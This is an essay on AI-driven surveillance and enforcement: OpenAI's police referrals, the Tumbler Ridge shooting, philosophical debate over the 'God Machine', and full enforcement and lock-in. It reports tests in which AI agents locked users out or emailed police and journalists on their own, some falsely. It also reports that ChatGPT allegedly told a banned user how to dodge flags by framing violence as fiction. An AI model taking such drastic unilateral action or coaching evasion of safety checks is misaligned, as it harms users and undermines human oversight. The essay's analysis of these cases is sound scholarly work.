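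Criminal courts start from a different principle. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The principle is harder to defend on practical grounds when those who escape could destroy cities, but the moral objection to punishing someone for resembling a criminal is just as strong.

### How OpenAI monitors ChatGPT

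OpenAI already runs a staged system of this kind on the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools first look for signs of danger in what users write and how they behave. These tools include reasoning models, classifiers that sort text into categories, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material.

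Trained staff then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or send it for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a method or a time.

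Bans and police referrals have separate thresholds. Breaking the rules on violence is enough for a ban, while a referral requires a judgement about what the user will do offline. OpenAI cannot reverse an arrest, whereas its *Transparency & content moderation* says that users can appeal against a ban and that the company will reverse it if they succeed.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, an earlier version of the policy published in August 2025, limited referrals to imminent threats of serious physical harm to others. It excluded self-harm because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that many people were angry to learn the company was scanning their chats at all.

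OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, but did not say how many led to charges, how many conversations it had screened or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the false-positive rate, and nobody can count the threats the system missed until someone acts on them. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates.

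By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per quarter. Those cases are often easier to judge, because possessing or sharing an abuse image is itself a crime and software can recognise known images. A violent message, however, may be a plan, a fantasy, a joke or a draft of a novel.

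Even an arrest may not show whether a referral was correct. OpenAI says that its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and as evidence it links to a report about a farmer in Brazil. The police accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo reports that the authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The child's survival doesn't show whether the referral saved his life or put a man who posed no danger in custody for nearly two months over his conversations with ChatGPT.

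### The Tumbler Ridge case

In the system's best-known failure, OpenAI's automated tools flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account and banned it for breaking the rules on violence. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained that the company did not tell the police because it had found no "credible and imminent planning". By then, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that some safety staff had wanted to alert the police.

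The teenager opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting banned users failed to recognise. Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, reviewed large parts of the chat history. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that he found the teenager had told ChatGPT about the ban, and that ChatGPT had explained what triggered the flag and suggested presenting violent material as fiction. Follman asked OpenAI whether its tools ever flagged the second account, but the company has not answered. If the tools did not flag it, the ban may have made the danger harder to see, since it closed the account that reviewers knew about.

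On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, before killing herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered the second account and gave it to them.

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary said that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria "several months ago" and would refer the original account if it found it today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported that OpenAI would not say exactly when the criteria had changed. If they changed before the shooting, applying them to old bans might have brought the account to light in time. According to The Logic's *Ottawa demands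 OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, the minister, Evan Solomon, soon asked for such a review, covering a year of flagged messages, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him that reassessments were under way.

On 21 September 2026 British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court to recover public costs such as policing, trauma care and a replacement school. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in that court. The province alleges that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the company's leaders refused. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, reports that the province also claims "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested these allegations. When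 the province sued, OpenAI had not yet answered the substance of any of the cases, and maintained that they should be heard in British Columbia. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history with her government, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

The province's first claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Sharma notes that no court has applied this duty to an AI company. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge risk, whereas OpenAI's reviewers see text from a stranger. But OpenAI chose to look for threats and had found this one.

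*Tarasoff* also shows how uncertain the effect of a warning can be. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. The patient killed Tatiana Tarasoff about two months later. A call to the RCMP in June 2025 might have led to a search, treatment or supervision, or to only a single visit.

Hindsight makes the original decision look easier than it was. OpenAI's reviewers did not know which accounts belonged to a future killer. To judge their threshold, a court or regulator would need to know how many equally alarming accounts in June 2025 belonged to people who never hurt anyone. OpenAI has not published that number. If there were five, calling the police about all of them would have done little harm, but with 50,000 the decision would have been much harder.

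### Should the law require companies to report?

Canadian privacy law does not require companies to tell the police about troubling behaviour. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national minimum threshold for reporting. Global News quotes his argument that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for getting them wrong. A common rule would also stop a dangerous user from choosing the company that reports least.

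Others want broader regulation. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged the government to cover chatbots in a new version of the law. The law has already failed twice, according to Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues for enforceable obligations, citing the gap between OpenAI's promises and its plans for keeping them. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

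BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that some experts urged caution. A company that must report threats has to look for them, so a reporting duty could turn private companies into a permanent arm of the police. It could also make people afraid to discuss violent thoughts, much as surveillance seems to have kept readers away from sensitive subjects online. Some of those people would have been asking for help, and a few might be dangerous.

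The penalties in such a law would affect the threshold as much as its wording. If a company could lose a lawsuit for staying silent but faced no penalty for a mistaken report, its safest course would be to report almost everything. At the rate of its latest quarter, OpenAI makes about 800 referrals a year. If ChatGPT has 800 million users, that is one for every million. A company that reported 0.01% of those users each year would send police 80,000 cases, a hundred times as many. Officers would have less time for each report, so a duty to report could make them more likely to overlook someone who goes on to kill.

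A narrower law could require companies to publish their criteria, the number of cases they review and refer, and what they later learn about the outcomes. This would give regulators the data they need to judge whether companies report too little or too much. The law could also set a common threshold without lowering it. It would not itself have caught the Tumbler Ridge account, but outside scrutiny might have led OpenAI to loosen its criteria sooner.

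ChatGPT now also intervenes without involving the police. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company may pause an account if this happens several times. A false positive here makes the user lose a conversation, so OpenAI can act on much weaker evidence than it would need for a referral to the police.

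### AI agents that report their users

OpenAI's referrals pass through human reviewers, but an AI agent with an email account could contact the police by itself. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes such behaviour in tests. Opus 4 frequently took drastic action when users were doing something seriously wrong, it had access to a command line, and its instructions told it to do something like "take initiative". It sometimes locked users out of systems or sent evidence to journalists and the police. In one example, it worked for a fictional drug company that planned to falsify clinical-trial data, and it tried to email American health regulators.

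Anthropic described the behaviour as frequent under these conditions but gave no percentage. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, said it appeared in tests with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions, not in normal use. The company warned that an agent with incomplete or misleading information could make false accusations, and advised users to be careful with instructions that encourage bold action.

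The software developer Theo Browne turned the scenario into a test called SnitchBench (2025). Models processed internal documents showing that a fictional healthcare company was hiding serious harm to patients. Browne told some simply to do their job and others to act boldly and follow their conscience. He counted how often each model contacted the authorities or the press. Models from several companies did so, and Browne reported the highest rate for xAI's Grok 4.

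Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of staged misconduct in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* and found that reporting rates differed greatly between model families. Telling a model to act morally raised the rate substantially. Giving it a more complex task lowered the rate, as did providing more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it more obvious things to do besides contacting a regulator. A single reporting rate would therefore mean little without the instructions and tools that produced it. The researchers also found fewer signs that the models realised they were being tested than comparable earlier work had.

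Some of the models' reports were plainly mistaken. When Anthropic tested 14 models with Petri (2025), a tool in which one AI invents situations to probe another, some tried to expose companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following the pattern of a whistleblowing story more than they were weighing the harm. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided it had closed the business, saw a routine $2 daily fee still leaving the account, and tried to report it to the FBI as a cybercrime.

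These were artificial tests of models that have since been replaced, and better judgement should prevent errors as crude as the one about the fee. But the base-rate problem would remain. Suppose that agents carry out a billion tasks a day, that one in a million involves a serious crime, and that agents wrongly suspect a crime in 0.01% of the innocent tasks. If they reported every suspicion, they would make about 100,000 false reports a day and at most 1,000 true ones. An agent also usually sees only part of the situation. A folder of falsified records could belong to someone committing fraud or to the investigator examining it.

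In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that an AI could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it has exhausted other options. For now, it wants Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no established way of handling such reports. Claude may still raise its concerns with the people it works for, or refuse to continue. This policy avoids most false accusations, but a user who is committing a crime can ignore the objection and finish the work without Claude.

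## Preventing wrongdoing instead of punishing it

A monitor that predicts wrongdoing could prevent it as well as report it. For example, a breath-test lock on the ignition can stop a drunk driver from starting the car, whereas a court can punish people who have already driven drunk. The locked-out driver still wants to go, though, and a machine that could change the driver's mind would make the lock unnecessary.

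Punishing a driver comes too late for anyone the driver has hit, and punishment deters only people who care about the penalty. But a court can examine what actually happened. When a lock or a police officer stops an act beforehand, nobody can be certain that the person would have gone through with it. That person can still challenge the intervention because they know about it, whereas someone whose wishes a machine has secretly changed doesn't know there is anything to challenge.

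### The God Machine

*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) is the best-known defence of changing people's intentions. The two philosophers argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with primitive technology, so people care mostly about those close to them and about the near future, yet they now have weapons that could kill millions. They therefore want scientists to look for means of moral enhancement, including drugs, that would make people more altruistic and fair. Critics replied that this would take away the freedom to do wrong. Savulescu and Persson answered by imagining a machine that really would take it away, and asking what would be so bad about that.

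Their story takes place in 2050. Genetic engineers modify human embryos so that outside equipment can measure and control individual neurons. A worldwide network sends the neurons' signals to powerful computers. The most powerful is the God Machine, which teaches and improves itself. It monitors every person's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds.

The machine acts only to prevent great harm, injustice or other grossly immoral behaviour. If someone intends to commit murder, it waits until he is certain to carry it out, then makes him change his mind. He feels revulsion at killing an innocent person and attributes this to his moral education. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes a later version in which the machine steps in just before or just after the decision, and adds that it might make the person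 forget the whole idea.

People in the story know that the machine exists, but not how often it intervenes. By 2050 it rarely needs to, because moral enhancement has left few people wanting to do serious wrong.

The machine ignores minor lies and infidelities. People disagreed about whether it should stop adultery or cheating in exams, and the machine decided to block only acts that would send someone to prison. The prisons then closed. In the 2016 version, the machine would prevent acts such as murder, torture and rape but allow acts such as petty theft and tax evasion. These examples don't fit the prison rule, since many countries imprison people for tax evasion.

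### Why little freedom might be lost

Savulescu and Persson accept that nobody living under the machine is free to commit murder, but they deny that people lose much as a result. The machine never interferes with those who choose to act well. They argue that such people still act freely, using an argument that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969.

Suppose a woman has a mechanism in her brain that would force her to make the right decision if she were about to make the wrong one. She weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing, so the mechanism never operates. She could not have decided to do wrong, but she seems to deserve as much credit as someone without the mechanism, because she decided for the same reasons. Persson and Savulescu conclude that people can act freely and responsibly even when they could not have acted differently.

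The machine interferes with people who choose to do serious wrong, but the law already forbids what they want to do. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that the machine goes further than the law, since people can break a law and risk the penalty. They think the acts are horrible enough to justify this. The would-be murderer also benefits in one respect, because changing his mind takes away less of his freedom than a life sentence would.

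Savulescu and Persson support this with John Stuart Mill's principle that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. But in *On Liberty* Mill also defended freedom of thought and feeling, which is hard to reconcile with the God Machine's method of changing people's thoughts.

### Submitting voluntarily

Savulescu and Persson define autonomy as the ability to make informed, rational decisions and act on them. By this definition, people who chose to connect themselves to the machine could remain autonomous even when it stopped them. Ulysses made a similar choice. He wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship to destruction, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. When they ignored his pleas, they respected the decision he had made while he could still think clearly. A man who feared his own violent temper might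 likewise connect himself to the machine so that it would stop him from attacking someone.

Some people in the story, the "freedom lovers", dislike the thought of interference, so they take extra courses, including cognitive behavioural therapy, to rid themselves of every bad intention. The machine then never has to act on them. Children would be connected without their consent, but could disconnect as adults. Savulescu and Persson point out that adults already shape children's desires, and would physically restrain a child who was about to kill someone.

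But a voluntary machine would offer little protection. Savulescu and Persson admit that criminals would probably not sign up, so eliminating crime would mean connecting some people by force. They expect there would be few such people if moral enhancement were widespread, but those few would probably include Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the people it is most important to stop.

Consent is also harder to obtain in the story than in Ulysses' case, because engineers modify the neurons at the embryo stage, before the person can agree to it. An adult who disconnected would presumably still have a brain that outside equipment could control.

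### The freedom to fall

The philosopher Harris (2010) began the exchange in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* with a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that the ability to do right has no moral worth without the freedom to do wrong. He thinks that being good requires a reasoned choice not to do wrong, and that merely doing no wrong is not enough.

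Douglas (2013), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, compares this with a traditional explanation that a good God permits evil because the freedom to do it is worth its terrible results. Persson and Savulescu reply by citing Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Ivan describes two parents who systematically abuse their small daughter, and asks why anyone should learn about good and evil if a child must suffer like this for it. They think any value in an abuser's freedom is tiny compared with the harm to the child.

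Harris also objects that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from smaller wrongs, such as petty theft. Harris likens submitting to the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu compare it instead to living under laws, which restrict citizens without enslaving them.

Harris replies to the Frankfurt argument by comparing the woman with the mechanism to someone sitting in a room without knowing that the door is locked. She is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu say that she nevertheless stays freely, because she wants to stay and her reasoning would be the same if the door were unlocked. They add a variation in which she could check the door but doesn't bother. They argue that it would be odd if whether she stayed freely depended on a lock she had freely chosen not to test.

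*Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) gives examples of people who lose an option without noticing. An official secretly cancels someone's passport, and the owner never tries to travel. The God Machine erases a man's ability to speak Italian while he sleeps, and he dies before he has occasion to use it. A seriously ill patient has saved painkillers for a possible suicide, and the God Machine replaces them with sugar pills, which the patient never takes. Harris thinks all three have suffered a loss.

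Harris is probably right, but his point is consistent with Frankfurt's argument, which concerns whether people deserve credit or blame for what they actually do. Harris's examples concern which options they have. Persson and Savulescu agree that the machine removes an option but deny that it is worth much, and people would more readily miss the ability to travel or speak Italian than the ability to commit murder.

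The painkillers are a harder case. Many people think a dying patient has a right to end her life, and many others think suicide is gravely wrong. If the machine's designers held the second view, they could take away something the patient reasonably valued without her ever finding out.

### Moral blindness

Harris takes his paper's title from another example. A machine clever enough to judge human intentions would have to think for itself, so its designers could not rely on it to follow their programme. It might conclude that beautiful sights and physical pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. The children would not know what they were missing, and Harris argues that by Savulescu and Persson's reasoning they would be no less free.

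The example goes well beyond the machine they describe, which acts only against grave wrongs. But in their original story the machine chooses its own limits, and nothing there would have stopped it from choosing broader ones.

Persson and Savulescu discuss reliability by comparing the machine with the Christian God, who would also know everyone's thoughts. They observe that billions of people are comfortable with this, and hardly anyone complains that God violates their privacy. A believer might answer that God is perfectly good, while a machine could malfunction. Persson and Savulescu respond that a God who lets people torture children may not be perfectly good, so the machine might be more reliable. Their response gives nobody a reason to trust a machine built by fallible people, though it may show that some believers are inconsistent.

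### Moral improvement and political power

Sparrow (2014), in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, questions whether changing what people do, or even what they feel, makes them morally better. Sedative gas could stop an assault, but nobody would say it had improved the attacker. Whisky can give people the courage to do wrong as well as right. On many accounts of morality, a better person responds to the right reasons. Such a person helps a stranger because the stranger needs help, and would act differently if the stranger didn't. A drug that made people generally loving or brave would not make them respond to these reasons.

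This objection has more force against moral enhancement by drugs than against the God Machine, whose inventors never claimed it would improve anyone. But it does reveal a practical difficulty. Pugh (2017) notes in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that people who cannot act on their immoral motives may still have them. A man who wants revenge could form the same plan every morning, and the machine would have to remove it every time.

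Sparrow's other objection is political. He argues that freedom depends on relations between people as well as the choices open to each person. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still a slave, because the master could interfere at any time. The God Machine could control any motive with the techniques it uses to prevent wrongdoing, so in Sparrow's view it takes away its subjects' freedom altogether, including the freedom of those it leaves alone.

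Sparrow also rejects the comparison with moral education. A teacher who tells a child that cruelty is wrong must be prepared to give reasons, and the child may eventually come up with a better argument. Someone who alters the child's brain treats the child as an object to adjust. He thinks this difference matters even if both methods produce the same brain.

Harris had asked how anyone could regulate, challenge or review the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could do so. It would decide borderline cases and could forbid an act that became common. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, would stay permanently on a black list, and others on a white list of permitted acts. If members were about to change either list, the machine would intervene in their minds to stop them.

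This restriction would prevent an assembly from legalising torture, but it would also give the people who write the permanent lists more power than any later parliament. Persson and Savulescu defend it by saying that Germans democratically elected Hitler in 1933, but President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor, and the Nazis never won a majority in a free election. The parliament that then gave him dictatorial powers is a better example of what Persson and Savulescu fear. Their solution works only if the people who write the lists are wiser than the parliaments they bind.

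Sparrow doubts that real governments would use such technology well. Making people docile is probably easier than making them respond to the right reasons, and dictators would find it more useful. He argues that a society would first need strong democratic institutions and citizens who respect one another's rights, and that such a society would probably not need the technology. This last claim is less convincing if a single person could cause mass destruction.

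### Intelligibility and praise

*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* (Young, 2020) questions whether the machine makes sense, given how philosophers usually understand beliefs, desires and intentions. An intention normally comes from what a person wants and believes. Suppose a woman hates her rival, wants him dead and believes that the cup in her hand contains poison. If the machine removes only her intention to give it to him, she still has every reason that led to it, and she may be baffled by her own change of heart. To make the change feel natural, the machine would also have to alter her hatred or her beliefs, and so change much more of her mind than the thought experiment suggests.

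The timing of the intervention raises a similar problem. Young considers a case where the intended victim faces an attacker just before the machine steps in. The victim knows about the machine, so he may feel no more fear than someone watching a horror film, but he learns that an acquaintance wants to kill him. Young suggests that it might be better for the machine to act sooner. However, it would then have to act on weaker evidence, because more people have murderous thoughts than form a firm intention to kill.

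Young's objection about praise depends on a difference between the God Machine and Frankfurt's mechanism. The woman in Frankfurt's argument doesn't know about the mechanism, and the philosopher telling the story knows that it never operated. In the God Machine's world, everyone knows that the machine could have changed their minds, and nobody can tell whether it did. A man who decides not to kill his enemy may deserve credit, but neither he nor anyone else can be sure that he does.

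This drawback seems small compared with the benefit of preventing murder, since people rarely expect praise for not killing anyone. It would matter more to someone who had overcome a strong temptation and wanted to know whether the achievement was his. The machine could solve the problem by telling people whenever it intervened, which would also let them complain. But they would then lose the feeling of complete freedom that they have in Savulescu and Persson's story.

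Young also doubts that the freedom lovers could be completely free while the machine was running. They might never want to do serious wrong, but they couldn't do it if they tried.

### What Persson and Savulescu concede

Harris accuses his opponents of contradicting themselves. In 2008 they argued that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, because even a few people with weapons of mass destruction could do enormous harm. By 2016 they described moral enhancement as strengthening the motivation to act well, yet they still defended a machine that gives people no choice.

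In their reply, *Enharrisment* (2016), Persson and Savulescu distinguish moral enhancement, which they say need not reduce freedom, from the God Machine, which does. They say the machine is not moral enhancement but might still be justified, because freedom must be balanced against other values, such as well-being. Harris presents part of this as a new admission, but Savulescu and Persson had already written in 2012 that the machine was not moral enhancement and could undermine autonomy.

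The dispute is then about how much freedom is worth. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the wider debate, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia's warning that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom", since moral behaviour matters regardless of how free it is. It also cites Bronstein, who doubts that moral perfection would be worth a large-scale loss of autonomy.

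Persson and Savulescu use the machine to test whether people have good reasons for their instinctive dislike of it. They don't expect anyone to build it in the foreseeable future, if ever. Sparrow thinks such a convenient invention can teach us little about real technologies. But imagining the machine removes the usual complaints about errors and cruelty, which makes it easier to see what else might be wrong with it.

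### A murder and a protest

Suppose a man has decided to poison his business partner. The God Machine removes the intention, so the partner lives and the man stays out of prison. Nearly everyone agrees that murder should be on the list of forbidden acts. Even a mistake might do little damage, because an innocent person has no intention to kill that the machine could remove, whereas someone wrongly detained could lose years. If the machine worked as described and did nothing else, Savulescu and Persson would have a strong case.

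Suppose a group decides to block a motorway in protest at their government's climate policy. A machine that stops only murder, torture and rape would let them go ahead, but one that stops whatever leads to prison, as in the 2012 story, might not. In July 2024 an English court sentenced five climate activists to between four and five years for conspiring to disrupt the M25, the motorway around London, by having protesters climb the gantries above it. The machine in the 2012 story would have made the five drop the plan.

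The prison rule in effect lets whoever writes the criminal law choose what the machine prevents. A government could stop a new kind of protest by making it punishable by prison, without reprogramming the machine. In countries where insulting the ruler carries a prison sentence, the machine would stop people from doing so.

People could at least challenge the punishment of the M25 activists. The activists had a public trial, newspapers argued about their sentences, and the Court of Appeal shortened the sentences in 2025. Under the God Machine, the five activists would have lost interest in the protest, believed that they had changed their own minds, and had no sentence to appeal against. The secrecy that makes the machine's intervention gentle for a would-be murderer would also keep the public, including people the protest might have persuaded, from learning that a protest had been prevented.

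Persson and Savulescu's own principle counts against blocking the protest. They regard interference with freedom as bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse, such as murder, torture or rape. They could also put peaceful protest on the permanent white list, but someone would have to decide whether blocking a motorway counts as peaceful, and what to do if the blockade delayed an ambulance.

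Leaving such questions to public opinion would not protect unpopular causes. For the sake of argument, Young defines gross immorality as whatever most members of a society agree is grossly immoral. Under that definition, a majority that considered a protest grossly immoral could have the machine prevent it, and the protesters would lose the chance to change the majority's mind.

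## Full enforcement and the correction of bad norms

Few economists or lawyers who study enforcement think a society should try to catch every offender. Economists have objected mainly to the cost, which AI is reducing. Some lawyers object that people sometimes find out a law is bad because somebody breaks it. Cheaper enforcement makes such discoveries less likely.

### The economics of incomplete enforcement

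In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published 1968) asked how many offences a society should permit. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. The expected penalty is the probability of conviction, *p*, multiplied by the size of the penalty, *f*. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which has an expected cost of $100.

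Becker adds up what a society loses through crime:

*L* = *D* + *C* + (*b* × *p* × *f* × *O*)

*O* is the number of offences, *D* is the harm they do minus the offenders' gain, and *C* is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of punishment. For fines, *b* is about zero, because someone else receives the money. For prison, *b* is more than one, because the prisoner loses years of freedom and taxpayers pay for the guards. The best policy minimises *L*, not the number of offences.

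In the invented example below, each offence does £100 of harm, the offenders' gains don't count, and the penalty is a fixed fine. AI detection costs 2% as much as detection by people.

| Offences detected | Number of offences | Harm | Cost of detection by people | Total loss | Cost of detection by AI | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | £100,000 | £10,000 | £110,000 | £200 | £100,200 |
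| 50% | 400 | £40,000 | £50,000 | £90,000 | £1,000 | £41,000 |
| 90% | 100 | £10,000 | £150,000 | £160,000 | £3,000 | £13,000 |
| 99% | 20 | £2,000 | £400,000 | £402,000 | £8,000 | £10,000 |

The best of these levels is 50% when people detect offences and 99% when AI does. Becker's model therefore gives little support to leniency once detection is cheap. He accepts that a society should eliminate all offences if catching and punishing offenders cost nothing and every offence did more harm than good.

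Stigler also calls cost the decisive reason for incomplete enforcement, but he mentions limits that AI would not remove. An agency could easily catch most guilty people if it were free to convict innocent ones too, but those convictions would weaken deterrence, since someone who may be punished anyway has less to lose by offending.

The other limit is political. When people stop seeing drinking or speeding as serious offences, legislators can cut the budget for enforcement and juries can acquit, which is easier than changing the statute. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39. Stigler thinks this variation in enforcement gives public policy a "desirable flexibility". A monitor that enforced every law automatically would remove that flexibility.

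### Penalties designed for rare detection

Police are expensive, so governments can save money by catching few offenders and punishing them severely. Becker observes that English-speaking countries tended to do this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Stigler points out that this approach has a limit, because a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000.

If detection becomes certain, the old penalties are far too high. In England, the usual fixed penalty for speeding is £100 and three points on the licence, and a driver who collects 12 points within three years is normally banned for at least six months. Suppose a commuter speeds once on each of 250 working days and has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting caught each time. The expected fine is 10p per offence, or £25 a year.

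With certain detection, the same habit would cost £25,000 a year, but the commuter would qualify for a ban on the fourth day. Most drivers would slow down and would then be penalised mainly for lapses of attention. Even one lapse a month would lead to a ban in the fourth month. The government would have to cut the fine from £100 to 10p to keep the expected fine unchanged.

### How breaking a law can change it

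Lower fines would not help if the law itself were wrong. Sex between men was a crime in Northern Ireland under Victorian statutes, and anal sex carried a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. England and Wales had legalised private acts between two men over 21 in 1967, but Northern Ireland had not. In practice, its authorities left such men alone. The government later told the European Court of Human Rights that it knew of no prosecution between 1972 and 1980 for an act that would clearly have been legal in England.

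In January 1976 police with a drugs warrant searched the Belfast home of Jeffrey Dudgeon, a shipping clerk and gay rights campaigner. They took letters and diaries that described his relationships, and questioned him for over four hours about his sex life. Prosecutors decided not to charge him, but by then he had complained to the European Commission of Human Rights.

Reform was unpopular. When the British government proposed it in 1978, the Protestant minister and politician Ian Paisley led a campaign called "Save Ulster from Sodomy", which collected nearly 70,000 signatures. The government dropped the proposal the next year. In October 1981 the court ruled by 15 votes to 4 that the law violated Dudgeon's right to a private life, and Parliament changed it in 1982.

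The court relied partly on the fact that the authorities had not enforced the law. It found no evidence that this had damaged moral standards, and no public demand for stricter enforcement. Years of tolerated lawbreaking had, in effect, tested what would happen without the law. The court also noted that most other member states no longer treated such acts as crimes, so lawbreaking in Northern Ireland was not the only cause of the reform.

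Under full enforcement, Dudgeon would probably have had a criminal record long before 1976, and the court would have had no period of tolerance to examine. If a machine had prevented the relationships, there would have been no letters for the police to find. He could still have complained that the law interfered with his private life, but he would have had much less evidence that repealing it was safe.

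### From full enforcement to lock-in

Civil disobedience means openly breaking a law to protest against it or another injustice. Kolt, citing Lazar, warns that perfect enforcement could suppress it. He adds that people who challenge a law through legal channels might receive a penalty before a court could hear them. Kolt and colleagues value law partly because it can adapt old rules to new conditions, but courts can do this only if someone brings them a case.

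Lazar imagines an online city, Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers make forbidden acts impossible. Nobody there can hit anyone or steal virtual property, and software blocks any message that breaks the rules. Lazar observes that a duty to obey the law makes sense only where people can disobey. A resident who thought a rule unjust could not break it, even if she were willing to accept the punishment.

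Some technology already works this way on a small scale. Stanford's internet law centre (Stanford CIS, 2010) describes three kinds of intervention from the work of the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. Traffic-light cameras make punishment more likely, speed bumps make the offence harder to commit, and a court order can remove an existing practice. In 2006, for example, an American court ordered the satellite television company EchoStar to disable the recording function on most of the video recorders in its customers' homes because they infringed a patent. Appeals delayed the order, and the parties settled in 2011.

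Zittrain fears that such control would make legal mistakes permanent. He asks what would have happened if censors had been able to destroy every copy of a banned book, such as James Joyce's *Ulysses*. American customs officers used to seize the novel, but many copies got through. In 1932 the publisher Random House had a copy brought from Europe to create a test case. By its lawyer's account, an inspector in New York was about to let the book in, and the publisher's representative had to insist that he seize it. The next year a judge ruled that the novel was not obscene. If the original ban had worked perfectly, there would have been no copy for him to rule on.

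Zittrain also notes that mass enforcement has traditionally needed many people's cooperation. Police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials leak evidence of abuse. A central system needs far fewer people, so fewer can refuse. He thinks the main remaining protection against a perfectly enforced mistake would be that other countries ban different things. Dudgeon benefited from that protection, but a single worldwide monitor would remove it.

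Together, these effects could produce lock-in, where people can no longer change the rules from within. People could no longer show that a rule was unnecessary by breaking it, there would be fewer test cases, and no police officer or juror could soften the rule in practice. The problem would be worse if the monitor learned its norms from how people behaved. Almost everyone would obey a rule because the monitor left them no choice, and it could mistake their obedience for agreement.

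The enforcer might also write the rules. Kolt points out that AI systems already draft legislation, and that an agent with influence over the laws that apply to it could make them more lenient. His example is an agent that relaxes cryptocurrency regulations because they obstruct its own transactions. Anthropic credits several Claude models with helping to write the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour, though people invited them to help.

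Rules could still change under lock-in. Kolt expects that AI might change laws too quickly for people to know what the laws currently require, or justify them with reasoning people can't follow. The laws might then change every day without any influence from the people who live under them.

### Replies

Defenders of full enforcement can argue that governments could lower penalties. In Becker's model, if detection costs nothing, the right fine equals the harm the offence does to other people, with no increase to make up for offenders who escape. If fines were small, protesters could afford to commit civil disobedience every day, even if they were always caught. Lower penalties would solve the problem of excessive punishment, but they wouldn't help if a machine blocked the act itself.

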